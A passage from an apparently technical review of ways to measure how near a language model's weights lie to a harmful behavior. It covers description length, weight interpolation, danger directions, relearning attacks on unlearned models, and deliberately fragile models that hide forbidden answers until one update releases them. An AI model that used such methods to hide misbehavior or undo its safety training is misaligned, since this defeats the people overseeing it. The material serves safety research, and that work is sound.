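where pᵢ is the prediction before the model trains on example i. If one plots the cost of each new answer against the number of examples seen so far, L is the area under the curve. A model that learns a behavior after a few examples has a small area, and one that learns it slowly has a large area.

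The total depends on the training procedure and the order of the examples. Perez and colleagues average over five random seeds and choose whichever of several kinds of model gives the shortest code, which adds a few bits to tell Bob which model to use. To save computing time, they send the answers in blocks and retrain only between blocks.

For fine-tuning, much of L has nothing to do with the target behavior. No model can predict the exact wording of a long harmful reply, so each reply costs many bits even after the model has learned to comply. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract this unavoidable part. Their excess description length is

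EDL = L − n·L_test,

where L_test is the fully trained model's average cost for a new example of the same kind.

Suppose two models each train on 100 yes-or-no questions, and both start with a loss of 1 bit per answer and end with a test loss of 0.1 bits. The first model's loss is 1 bit on each of the first five answers and 0.1 bits on each of the remaining 95, so L is 14.5 bits and EDL is 4.5 bits. The second model's loss falls evenly from 1 bit to 0.1 bits, so L is 55 bits and EDL is 45 bits. The second model absorbed ten times as much information during training, even though both models started and finished with the same performance.

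Random answers show why the subtraction matters. If a coin flip decides every answer, each takes about 1 bit to encode during training and 1 bit afterwards, so the excess is near zero. The model may memorize the answers, but it learns nothing that helps with new questions. The excess can be negative if training makes the model worse on new examples, for instance because the learning rate is too high.

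Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of language models, on tasks from arithmetic to following instructions. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits from a single example were often enough to produce much of its best performance. Teaching a model to perform comparably took orders of magnitude more information.

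The number of bits is still ambiguous on its own, because a short rule such as the cipher takes few bits to teach. The comparison is more convincing when it includes a model known to lack the ability, as in the control experiments for fine-tuning. A low number would not be surprising for refusals, because a chatbot that refuses can already follow instructions.

Donoway and colleagues also show that structure learned on rare inputs contributes proportionally little to excess description length. If a model learned to misbehave on only one prompt in 10,000, this would hardly affect an average over ordinary prompts. An experimenter studying such a behavior would have to measure the excess on the rare prompts separately.

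The number of bits in the training data also differs from the number in the weights. Alice's messages encode only the answers, although Bob ends up with the trained weights as well. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove a connection between the two quantities for networks that fit their training answers almost perfectly. They start with the total length of Alice's messages and subtract the number of bits the final model needs to encode the training answers, instead of the number it needs for new examples. On average, the result is at least the number of bits needed to specify the trained weights to someone who already has the questions and the training procedure. It is therefore an upper limit on how much information separates the starting point from the trained network, but not on how far apart the two are in parameter space.

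#### The length of the shortest program

Parameters, examples and prompts are all ways to adapt a model, and program length puts them on one scale. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style or format to use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make this claim precise. They define the complexity of a task, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a chosen score δ:

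C(T_δ | θ) = min {length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ}.

Here T is the task. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it.

The program may contain adapter weights, compressed training examples or a compressed prompt. Its length includes these and the code that uses them, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program. No algorithm can compute the minimum length, so any working program gives only an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, and found 151-kilobyte programs that gave strong performance on some of these tasks.

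They also compared checkpoints from different stages of training. Pretrained checkpoints of two models could reach strong performance, but the best-performing programs were typically megabytes to gigabytes long. After post-training, the models reached the same performance with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. Post-training thus made it much easier to specify behavior that the pretrained checkpoints could already reach.

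A short program for a behavior doesn't imply a short distance in parameter space, since the program may leave every weight unchanged. For example, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals is a short program for compliance. The drift hypothesis concerns changes to the weights, so an experimenter testing it would have to exclude programs that work through prompts.

The complexity also depends on the choice of programming language. In theory, changing the language adds at most a constant that is the same for every task. That constant is negligible next to a gigabyte but could exceed the 208 bits in the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained.

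### What a small count leaves out

The number of parameters needed depends heavily on how the experimenter chooses them. Larsen and colleagues trained their image classifiers once with all the weights free, then again in a slice made from the main directions of that first run. These slices needed only 20 to 60 dimensions to reach full accuracy, far fewer than random slices. But the directions came from a run that had already reached the target, and the count leaves out the information they contain. TinyLoRA's count also leaves out the information in its directions, which come from decomposing the model's own weight matrices.

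Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025) give some evidence in *Sparsity May Be All You Need* that the choice of directions matters less. They trained random subsets of a model's weights, got results competitive with LoRA at a similar number of trainable parameters, and concluded that this number matters more than the adapter's structure. However, even at its smallest setting LoRA trains far more than 13 numbers, so the comparison provides little evidence about very small counts, where a poor choice of directions leaves training with few alternatives.

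Counts can also depend on how the network represents its function. In the two-weight network, the curve w₁w₂ = 2 contains the settings that double the input. A random straight line through the starting point meets this curve 61 percent of the time from (1, 1) and 98 percent of the time from (10, 0.1). If the required success rate is 90 percent, the threshold training dimension is 2 for the first setting and 1 for the second, although the two networks behave identically. The number of individual weights that must change is 1 in both cases, because doubling either weight is enough. But that number can change under the invertible matrices that Bakman and colleagues used, which can turn a change to one weight into a change to a whole column of weights.

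The weights can also move any distance, even when the count is small. Suppose a single trained number shifts each of seven billion weights up or down by 0.003, in a fixed pattern. Training then adjusts only one parameter, but the model moves as far as it would under random noise of that size. That is about 3,500 times as far as it moved in the harmful fine-tuning that Chen and colleagues measured.

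An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by reporting the length of the weight change with the count, or by setting a maximum length and finding the smallest count that works within it. A comparison of two checkpoints should use the same random directions for both. TinyLoRA derives its directions from each checkpoint's weights, so its counts for two checkpoints could differ because of the directions as well as the checkpoints' positions relative to the target set.

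## Comparing with a model that already has the behavior

All the measures so far start from one model and search for the target behavior. If a network with that behavior already exists, an experimenter can use it as a reference model and examine the path to it through parameter space. The reference might be a copy of Llama-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on harmful examples, or a checkpoint from before safety training. It must have the same architecture as the model under study, so that every weight has a counterpart.

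### The line between two models

Because the reference θ_R belongs to the target set, the distance from the model θ to that set is at most ‖θ_R − θ‖, preferably with layer-wise normalization. A better bound comes from testing mixtures of the two models:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ + αθ_R,

where α runs from 0 to 1. At perhaps 20 values of α, the experimenter records the score on the target behavior and the loss on ordinary text. If the score first reaches the threshold at α*, the target set is at most α*‖θ_R − θ‖ away.

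The reference is seldom the point in the target set closest to the model, and the line from the model to the reference seldom passes through that point. Suppose the target behavior for the two-weight network is to multiply its input by at least 2. The model is at (1, 1), and the reference at (3, 1) triples the input. The reference is 2 away, and the line enters the target set at (2, 1), which is 1 away. The nearest suitable setting is (1.41, 1.41), which is 0.59 away in a different direction. Fine-tuned references have the same drawback, since training usually continues after the behavior appears and also changes weights unrelated to it.

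The loss along the line shows whether the mixtures still work. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a weighted average of its values at the two ends:

B = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ) − αL(θ_R)].

If B is close to zero, the two models are linearly mode connected, and every mixture of their weights performs about as well as the endpoints. A behavior that switches on partway along the line between them therefore does so in a working network. If B is large, the mixtures in the middle may write gibberish, and their behavior scores mean little.

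Barriers tend to be low between models fine-tuned from the same starting weights. *Agentic-VLA* (2026) relies on this when it averages the weights of robot controllers that share one pretrained model, and warns that averaging independently trained networks usually works badly. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) mixes the weights of two fine-tuned versions of a traffic-scene generator, one trained for dangerous driving and the other for realistic driving. The mixed models' rewards stayed high and exceeded the weighted average of the two original models' rewards.

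A high barrier does not prove that two models are far apart in any useful sense. The two-weight settings (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both return the input unchanged, but the point halfway between them, (5.05, 5.05), multiplies it by 25.5. If the loss is half the squared error and the inputs have an average square of 1, the barrier on the straight line is about 300. Yet the curve w₁w₂ = 1 joins the two settings with no change in loss. Drift along flat directions can follow such curves, so it could still connect two models despite a barrier on the straight line between them.

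### Subtracting weights to get a direction

The difference v = θ_R − θ also gives a direction in parameter space. The cosine between v and the weight change δ from some new training shows how closely that training heads toward the reference:

cos(δ, v) = δ·v / (‖δ‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine between a weight change and v is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A random change to seven billion weights typically has a cosine of only about 0.00001 with v, so even 0.01 is far above chance. But the weight changes from two rounds of fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may have a fairly high cosine just because both rounds teach the same reply format. A better baseline than chance is therefore the cosine between v and the weight change from training on harmless data of the same kind.

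Computing the direction from two fine-tuned copies of the model removes some of this shared change. One copy is trained on replies that show a trait and the other on replies that show its opposite, and the second copy's weights are subtracted from the first's. Researchers computed such a direction for "evil" behavior and compared it with the weight changes from fine-tuning on data that causes emergent misalignment and on control data. With a few exceptions, cosine similarity distinguished the two kinds of data, so the method detected emergent misalignment without needing a prompt that made the model misbehave. However, someone must first write or generate examples of the trait, so the method could miss a goal that nobody has thought to demonstrate.

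In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked models' movement along such directions during harmless fine-tuning. They trained one copy of each model on unsafe replies and another on human preferences for safe replies, then subtracted the original weights from both to get a danger direction and a safety direction. The original model became steadily less safe when moved along the danger direction and safer when moved along the safety direction.

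Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 everyday instructions from the public Dolly dataset. The model's movement along the danger direction grew throughout training, while its movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. Movement along the danger direction first rose quickly from 0 to 6.0, but the safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. Later the movement slowed, yet the score dropped below 1.0. How far a model has moved toward a dangerous reference is therefore a poor guide to how much of the behavior has appeared. They found the same steady movement in two Llama models and with a second dataset, although one of the six combinations of model and dataset lost safety more evenly.

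Part of the movement may reflect the training method rather than danger. The unsafe copy learned by imitating replies, as the models did when they trained on Dolly, whereas the safe copy learned from comparisons between replies. Any imitation training might therefore move the weights partly along the danger direction. Training a third copy to imitate safe replies would show how large this effect is.

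#### Scoring single examples

Wang and colleagues also used the directions to predict which harmless examples damage safety most. For each example z, they calculate the change ΔW that one gradient step would make to each weight matrix m, and add up

cos(ΔW_m, danger_m) − cos(ΔW_m, safety_m)

over all the matrices that training changes. A first-order approximation explains what this score captures. If θ′ is the model after one step of size η on z, then

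(θ′ − θ)·(θ_danger − θ) ≈ η[L(z, θ) − L(z, θ_danger)].

Under this approximation, an example pushes the model toward the dangerous reference if the reference gives the example's reply a higher probability than the model does.

To test the score, Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in Dolly by risk, divided them into five groups of 1,000, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterward.

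| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.27% | 29.45% | 10.18% | 7.27% | 2.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.82% | 57.27% | 37.45% | 5.27% | 4.73% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 45.27% | 14.73% | 5.45% | 2.55% | 0.36% |

Across all the models, datasets and danger directions, the success rate fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 comparisons. Scores calculated on Qwen3-8B also ranked the groups correctly for the 32-billion-parameter version. This is good evidence that directions toward a reference contain information about later behavior, because the scores predicted the behavior of models that did not yet exist.

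The predictions depend on which weights the experimenter uses to calculate the gradients. Wang and colleagues chose weights at which small movements along the two directions changed safety a lot. When they used less sensitive weights, the success rate for the highest-risk group fell from 71.27 to 38.36 percent, and the groups no longer ranked correctly. Equal movement toward the same reference can therefore have very different effects at different checkpoints.

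### Distance as a predictor of relearning

The natural reference for an unlearned model is the original model, which still has the knowledge. If distance in parameter space measured nearness to the behavior well, unlearned models farther from the original should resist relearning better.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this on small image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then used various methods to make it forget some unusual images of airplanes. Accuracy on the forgotten images fell to around 50 percent. For many of the methods, fine-tuning on only the other images brought it back to nearly 100 percent. A network trained from scratch without those airplane images stayed at 50 percent after the same fine-tuning, so the recovery could not have come from the other images alone.

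Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted resistance to relearning, as did whether the two models were linearly mode connected. They then designed methods that push the weights away from the original during unlearning, and the resulting models resisted relearning much better than those produced by earlier methods. TAR, a safeguard that trains against simulated attacks, added no resistance in the same tests. The success of the new methods is stronger evidence that distance matters than a correlation is, though pushing a model farther away also changes which weights move.

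Distance performs less well as a measure in results for language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) made Llama models with one billion and three billion weights forget facts about fictional authors. They measured knowledge by extraction strength, which is near 1 if the model can recite an answer from the beginning and near 0 if it cannot complete the answer even from a long opening. The attack trained each model on both the forgotten facts and the facts it was meant to keep.

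In the one-billion-weight model, two unlearning methods moved the weights by almost the same distance, 0.77 for RMU and 0.75 for NPO. Under attack, extraction strength rose by 0.64 for RMU but only 0.21 for NPO. In the larger model, a method that deletes selected neurons moved the weights by 192, more than 100 times as far as NPO, yet the model relearned slightly more than it did after NPO.

#### Which weights moved

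Chen, Hsieh and colleagues propose a measure called FRAG, short for "Forget–Retain Alignment Gap", which takes into account where the change occurred. Let W_ij be the weight from input j to output i of a layer. Let f_j be the average strength of input j on text the model should forget, and r_j its strength on text the model should keep. The importance of the weight for each kind of text is

F_ij = |W_ij| f_j/r_j and R_ij = |W_ij| r_j/f_j.

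If D contains the squared change to every weight, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

The score is high if unlearning mostly changed weights that matter for the forgotten text but not for the retained text. The gradient of W_ij is proportional to the strength of input j, so if that input is inactive on the retained text, training on that text cannot undo the change to that weight. The argument is weaker when the attacker also has the forgotten text, because that text activates the input. The correlations in the table come from this harder case.

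| Checkpoints | Correlation of distance with relearning | Correlation of FRAG with relearning |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| 24, without the new pruning method | −0.10 | −0.74 |
| Larger model only, without the new pruning method | +0.13 | −0.71 |

These are rank correlations, and a perfect predictor of resistance would score −1. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues had designed a pruning method on the same principle as FRAG, so they repeated the analysis without the models pruned that way to check that FRAG's predictive power did not come only from them. FRAG kept most of its predictive power, while the correlation for distance almost disappeared.

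The comparison does not rule out distance as a useful predictor. With 30 independent checkpoints, a measured correlation of −0.36 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.64 to 0. These checkpoints come from two starting models, so they are not independent, and the real uncertainty is probably larger. The correlations also use the rise in extraction strength, although the models started from different levels. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* points out that such rises are hard to compare unless the starting scores match.

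FRAG also has trouble ranking methods that change nearly all the weights a little. In the larger model, its average score was 0.007 for RMU and 0.002 for NPO, which wrongly ranks RMU as more resistant to relearning. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates these methods only coarsely. It distinguishes them much better from pruning, which changes a small share of the weights a lot. FRAG also needs examples of the knowledge to be forgotten, so it cannot detect behaviors that nobody has specified.

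### When a wrecked model looks robust

If unlearning destroys a model's ability to produce sensible text, the model can look robust because it is far from the original and relearns nothing. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues created such a model by setting the largest 3 percent of the weights in certain layers to zero. The result was 236 away from the original, and its extraction strength was 0.033 after training on the retained facts. Their own pruning method removed the same share of weights, but it moved the model by 111, and extraction strength recovered from 0.062 to 0.099. The first model scored 0.000 for general usefulness, against 0.405 for the second, even though it looks better by distance or relearning alone.

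A model that has forgotten nothing can look robust to relearning because it has nothing to relearn. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until its weights were a distance of about 404 from the original weights. Its accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 percent, then by another 2.7 points during the relearning attack. Anyone who looked only at the large distance and the lack of recovery would conclude that unlearning had worked.

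Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, separate these cases by measuring how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of the weights. They estimate it from the squared gradients on a given text, once for hazardous text and once for general text from Wikipedia. They then gave 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same relearning attack:

- Three versions had almost no change in sensitivity on hazardous text and regained at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions.
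- Five had large changes on hazardous text but small ones on general text, and regained between 5.9 and 30.2 points.
- Three had changes of more than 11 percent on general text and regained at most 1.2 points, because they had already collapsed.

Without the measurement on general text, the three collapsed versions would look like the most successful defenses. Versions that changed more on hazardous text also relearned more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Much of that correlation may be trivial, since the versions that hardly changed had little to recover.

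An experimenter can avoid these errors by including a model in the comparison only if it has lost the target behavior and kept its general abilities. The same check applies to a checkpoint that seems far from a harmful reference, because damage to its general abilities could explain both the distance and the absence of harmful behavior.

### Why a perpendicular update can still cause harm

A cosine of zero between a planned update and a danger direction seems reassuring, but it describes only the first step. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that gradient descent can turn toward directions that were perpendicular to it at the start. They consider the small set of directions in which changes to the weights alter a model's safe replies most. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H is the matrix of its second derivatives,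 the movement after a short training time t is approximately

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg.

Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, Hg may have one.

For example, let x be a weight on which safety depends and y a weight needed for a new task. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −y + xy. The initial gradient is (0, −1), which is perpendicular to the safety direction, so training at first changes only y, which reaches about t after training time t. But the slope of the loss along x equals y, so as y grows, training also moves x, which reaches about −t²/2. If the damage to safety is x²/2, it is about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

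Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law for early training. The proof assumes that the curvature pushes the weights into the sensitive directions. They did not measure whether it does, because the calculation takes too much compute for large models, but they still call the damage inevitable. Their experiments show that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, and that fully fine-tuned models tend to become more harmful when their total weight change overlaps more with those directions. For adapters, the overlap did not clearly predict harm. Because the overlap is calculated from the weight change at the end of training, it also cannot show whether the update began perpendicular to those directions and turned toward them later.

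In the trajectories that Wang and colleagues recorded, movement along their danger direction was fastest at the beginning, rather than starting slowly and accelerating. This does not refute the theory, because the danger direction need not be among the theory's sensitive directions, but it suggests that harmless fine-tuning can move a model toward a dangerous reference from the start.

Keeping an update perpendicular throughout training may not help either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies directions in a model's activations that encode the character it adopts. Removing these directions from the activations during training eliminated broad misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Removing them from the weight gradients instead left misalignment at 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without intervention. The two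 experiments trained different sets of weights, so the comparison is imperfect. But the gradient filter applied to every update, so curvature cannot have turned the updates back toward the removed directions, and training evidently produced the behavior another way.

Overlap still has predictive value when it is large. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, study how fine-tuning on a few examples changes a model's answers to other inputs. Each example has directions in parameter space that change the model's output on it, and gradient descent moves mostly within the space that these directions span. Let γ be the smallest typical rate at which movement within this space changes the outputs on other inputs. Let r be the size of the errors that fine-tuning has to correct, and σ the fastest rate at which moving the weights corrects them. The weights must then move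 by at least about r/σ, and the average squared change on other inputs is at least

c(γr/σ)²,

where c is a constant.

Training a model on one input can change its output on others. In a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, gradient descent raises the output on (1, 0) by 1 by raising w₁ by 1. This also raises the output on (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6, even though the model was not trained on that input. A smaller learning rate would not prevent this, because w₁ would still have to rise by 1 in total. In experiments with linear and simple nonlinear models, Awasthi and colleagues found that the overlap between gradient directions predicted these side effects, while the distance the weights moved and the similarity of the inputs did not.

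The bound applies to squared error and a few training examples, and it weakens as the number of examples grows. It also counts every change in output, harmful or not. Within those limits, it is compatible with Springer and colleagues' argument. Awasthi and colleagues show that overlap forces side effects if the directions available to training barely change, while Springer and colleagues describe how side effects can arise even when the overlap starts at zero. A large overlap is therefore a reason to expect that fine-tuning will change other behavior, but a small overlap at the start of training does not rule out the target behavior appearing later.

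## Comparing checkpoints that perform equally well

Testing the drift hypothesis requires checkpoints that behave alike but may lie at different distances from a target behavior. The two-weight network, whose output is w₁w₂x, shows how large these differences can be on a single plateau. The target behavior is doubling the input. With every setting in the table, the network returns the input unchanged, and one curve of constant loss connects these settings.

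| Setting (w₁, w₂) | Distance to the nearest setting that doubles the input | Change in the product after one gradient step, relative to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.59 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| (5, 0.2) | 0.20 | 12.5 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.10 | 50 |

By both measures, the network gets steadily nearer to the target along the curve, although no behavioral test would register the movement.

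### Hair-trigger networks on the same plateau

In work presented at ICML 2026, Bakman and colleagues proved that an invertible matrix A can make a larger network fragile without changing its outputs, so no input-output test can reveal the difference.

The fragile network also lies on the same plateau as the original. The result of the gradient step depends on A only through AᵀA, so one can always choose a symmetric A with positive eigenvalues. Every mixture (1 − s)I + sA, where I is the identity matrix and s runs from 0 to 1, is then invertible. Raising s from 0 to 1 therefore moves the weights from the original network to the fragile one without changing any output, but nothing in the proof suggests that the noise in training would follow this path.

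In a short summary of their work, Bakman and colleagues state a second theorem, that a network with h hidden neurons can be arranged so that a single update makes it produce up to h − 1 forbidden answers. They tested this by hiding random sequences in a language model until an update released them. The number of sequences they could hide grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights they trained.

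They also built fragile versions of two chat models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, in three domains. The safety test used harmful questions, the honesty test used trivia, and the privacy test used questions about invented authors, whose details the model was supposed to have forgotten. The table gives the scores of the fragile models before and after one gradient step on three harmless datasets.

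| Fragile model and score | Before | After Alpaca instructions | After Dolly instructions | After school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, safe replies | 94.7% | 42.7% | 43.3% | 93.7% |
| Llama, correct trivia answers | 54.9% | 6.2% | 52.6% | 54.9% |
| Llama, score on forgotten facts | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral, safe replies | 97.5% | 46.0% | 48.5% | 91.2% |
| Mistral, correct trivia answers | 61.4% | 12.6% | 18.5% | 52.8% |
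| Mistral, score on forgotten facts | 0% | 100% | 17.5% | 0% |

The ordinary versions barely changed. Llama's trivia accuracy, for example, went from 58.8 to 58.2 percent after the Alpaca step.

The fragile Llama model stayed honest after a step on Dolly but became dishonest after a step on Alpaca, even though both datasets are collections of everyday instructions. Two probes made from similar data can therefore give different estimates of how near a checkpoint is to a behavior.

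Step size also matters. According to the short summary, the failure persists across step sizes, but the full paper reports it only for steps of 0.001 and 0.0001. With a step of 0.00001, the construction did not work. The altered Llama model already gave unsafe replies to almost half of one set of harmful requests before the update, and the update changed little.

Bakman and colleagues made these models fragile on purpose, so their results show that such fragility is possible but not how often it occurs. The researchers suggest that milder forms may arise naturally, such as misbehavior that appears after many harmless updates instead of one, but they leave this as an open question. Answering it requires comparing checkpoints that nobody designed to be fragile.

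### A protocol for matched checkpoints

A fair comparison has to rule out every other reason why two checkpoints might need different amounts of fine-tuning. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Train several networks independently, with different initial weights and data orders, and save checkpoints throughout a plateau in each.
2. From each network, choose an early and a late checkpoint whose loss, general abilities and score on the target behavior match within noise.
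3. Fix the probe, meaning the fine-tuning data, the optimizer, the learning rate, the threshold and the budget.
4. Start both checkpoints with the same optimizer state, normally by resetting it, and make sure that both come from a part of training with the same learning rate.
5. Fine-tune each checkpoint with several random orders of the data, using the same orders for both, and run the jobs in random sequence.
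6. Subtract the early checkpoint's fine-tuning cost from the late checkpoint's, and count each network's difference as one observation.

Checkpoints are hard to match on the target score when that score is near zero, because a few hundred requests cannot distinguish between very low compliance rates, even if checkpoints with those rates need different amounts of fine-tuning. An experimenter should therefore also compare the probabilities that the checkpoints assign to compliant replies. Setting the largest acceptable difference in advance helps, because a small test will rarely find a significant difference between two models.

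The optimizer state can matter because Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. A checkpoint that resumes with saved averages takes different first steps from one that starts without them, which could decide the result when the behavior appears within a few steps. Running the jobs in random order makes it less likely that a change in the equipment or training software partway through affects only the late checkpoints.

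Repeating the fine-tuning many times on one network cannot replace training more networks. Suppose the true change in cost between early and late checkpoints varies from network to network with a standard deviation of 30 steps, and fine-tuning noise adds another 30 steps to each measurement. Ten measurements on one network seem to give a standard error of 9.5 steps. As an estimate of what happens in networks generally, however, the result has a standard error of

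√(30² + 30²/10) ≈ 31 steps.

One measurement on each of ten networks reduces this to

√((30² + 30²)/10) ≈ 13 steps.

Training ten language models takes a lot of compute, but suitable small ones already exist. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the public Pythia models, for a total of ten runs at each of five sizes. Training was stable across the runs, with some exceptions.

### Equal loss, different results after further training

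In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) come closest to such a comparison. They trained transformers to fill in missing words in artificial text. Because they had written the rules that generated the text, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and check how near each network came to it. They then froze each network, trained a simple classifier on its features, and tested how well the classifier identified hidden properties of a sentence, such as its grammatical structure.

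Accuracy on these tasks, which the models had not been trained on, continued to rise with further training after the loss had converged. The gain was 1.6 percent on text from a random grammar and 4.0 percent on text from a simpler random process.

The gains are small, and the evidence that they would recur in other networks is limited. One of the main comparisons has error bars from five repetitions of the classifier on a single pretrained network, and another has no error bars. The loss was still approaching its minimum, so the later checkpoints may have learned a little more about the text. The comparisons also measure accuracy after a fixed amount of training rather than the amount of fine-tuning needed to reach the target behavior, though a large difference in one would usually imply a difference in the other.

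Liu and colleagues produced larger differences by changing how they trained the networks. They trained one network with an additional objective meant to make it worse at later tasks without raising its loss. They also tested a lookup table, which supplied the exact probabilities of the missing word as features.

| Source of the features | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
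|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had the lowest possible loss but the worst results, so low loss on the training task is not enough to make other tasks easy to learn. As with the fragile chat models, the harmful training shows only that such differences are possible. The ordinary checkpoints are better evidence of what training does by itself, and they differed much less.

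#### Equal scores at different losses

Checkpoints can also have equal test scores when their losses differ. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. Many of these checkpoints did no better than chance on exam questions or school mathematics when given only a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on the task raised some of them above chance, but not the weaker ones. More fine-tuning data brought still weaker checkpoints above chance.

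Snell and colleagues used this pattern to predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. If L is a checkpoint's pretraining loss, they model its accuracy as

accuracy = B + a·max(E − L, 0).

Accuracy stays at the floor B until the loss falls below E, then rises with slope a. Fine-tuning on D examples moves the turning point to

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are fitted to the results. Extrapolating to the handful of examples in a prompt predicted the ordinary turning point to within 0.1 units of loss on four tasks. In some cases the prediction worked for models trained with four times as much computing power. *Amuro and Char* (2024) likewise compared fine-tuning at successive checkpoints, and found that models improved on average at tasks they had never learned in pretraining.

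Equal scores therefore do not imply equal nearness, but the loss was still improving across these checkpoints, and it explained most of the difference. Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss performed similarly after fine-tuning, which is evidence against large hidden differences at equal loss, at least for the abilities they tested. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models did better at equal loss, possibly because their networks had almost reached the lowest possible loss, while models trained on real text still have much to learn. Differences that loss doesn't capture may become visible only once loss has stopped improving.

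#### Longer training and lower learning rates

Longer training can also make a model easier to damage. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with one billion weights, to follow instructions. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on instruction following than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on science questions. A model with seven billion weights did not show this reversal within 3 trillion tokens.

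Checkpoints from one public training run are usually saved at different learning rates, because developers lower the rate as training proceeds. Springer and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, and separately fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. Both changes did more damage to models that had been trained on more tokens.

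In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute much of this sensitivity to the falling learning rate. In ordinary gradient descent, the largest curvature of the loss tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then fluctuates around that value. Lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises this limit from 2,000 to 20,000. Language models are trained with more complicated optimizers, so the formula is only a rough guide for them.

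Two of the models that Rofin and colleagues examined, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, trained for a long time at a constant learning rate before the rate fell. Sensitivity to random noise stayed flat during the constant stage and rose steeply when the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, fine-tuning also began to cause more forgetting at that point. The timing suggests that lowering the rate caused these changes, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved this. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that lowering the rate improves pretraining scores but makes models less adaptable.

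The experiments with smaller models do not fully separate the effect of training length from that of learning rate. Every run ended at a learning rate of zero, but longer runs spent more steps at low rates, which gave the curvature more time to rise.

Rofin and colleagues' results from the constant stage are the most relevant to drift. As SmolLM3 trained at a constant learning rate, its weights kept changing, but fine-tuning altered the internal features of successive checkpoints by about the same amount. If drift had steadily made the model easier to change, this amount should have grown. However, the result comes from one model, whose loss was probably still falling, and it concerns change in general. A model could move closer to a particular behavior without becoming easier to change overall.

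A late checkpoint may look nearer to a harmful behavior only because the same step disturbs it more. An experimenter can avoid this confusion by choosing both checkpoints from a stage with a constant learning rate. Another option is to lower the rate to zero in the same way from each checkpoint, but this changes the weights and may move them off the plateau.

The probe's learning rate needs to be chosen with similar care. Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning at a higher rate changed a model's features more, even when it reached the same fine-tuning loss. Training at a given rate is also less stable when the model's loss has steeper curvature. To test whether the result depends on the learning rate, researchers could measure how much fine-tuning each checkpoint needs at one shared rate, then repeat the measurement at the best rate found for each checkpoint by an equally thorough search.

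### Abilities that appear only in some runs

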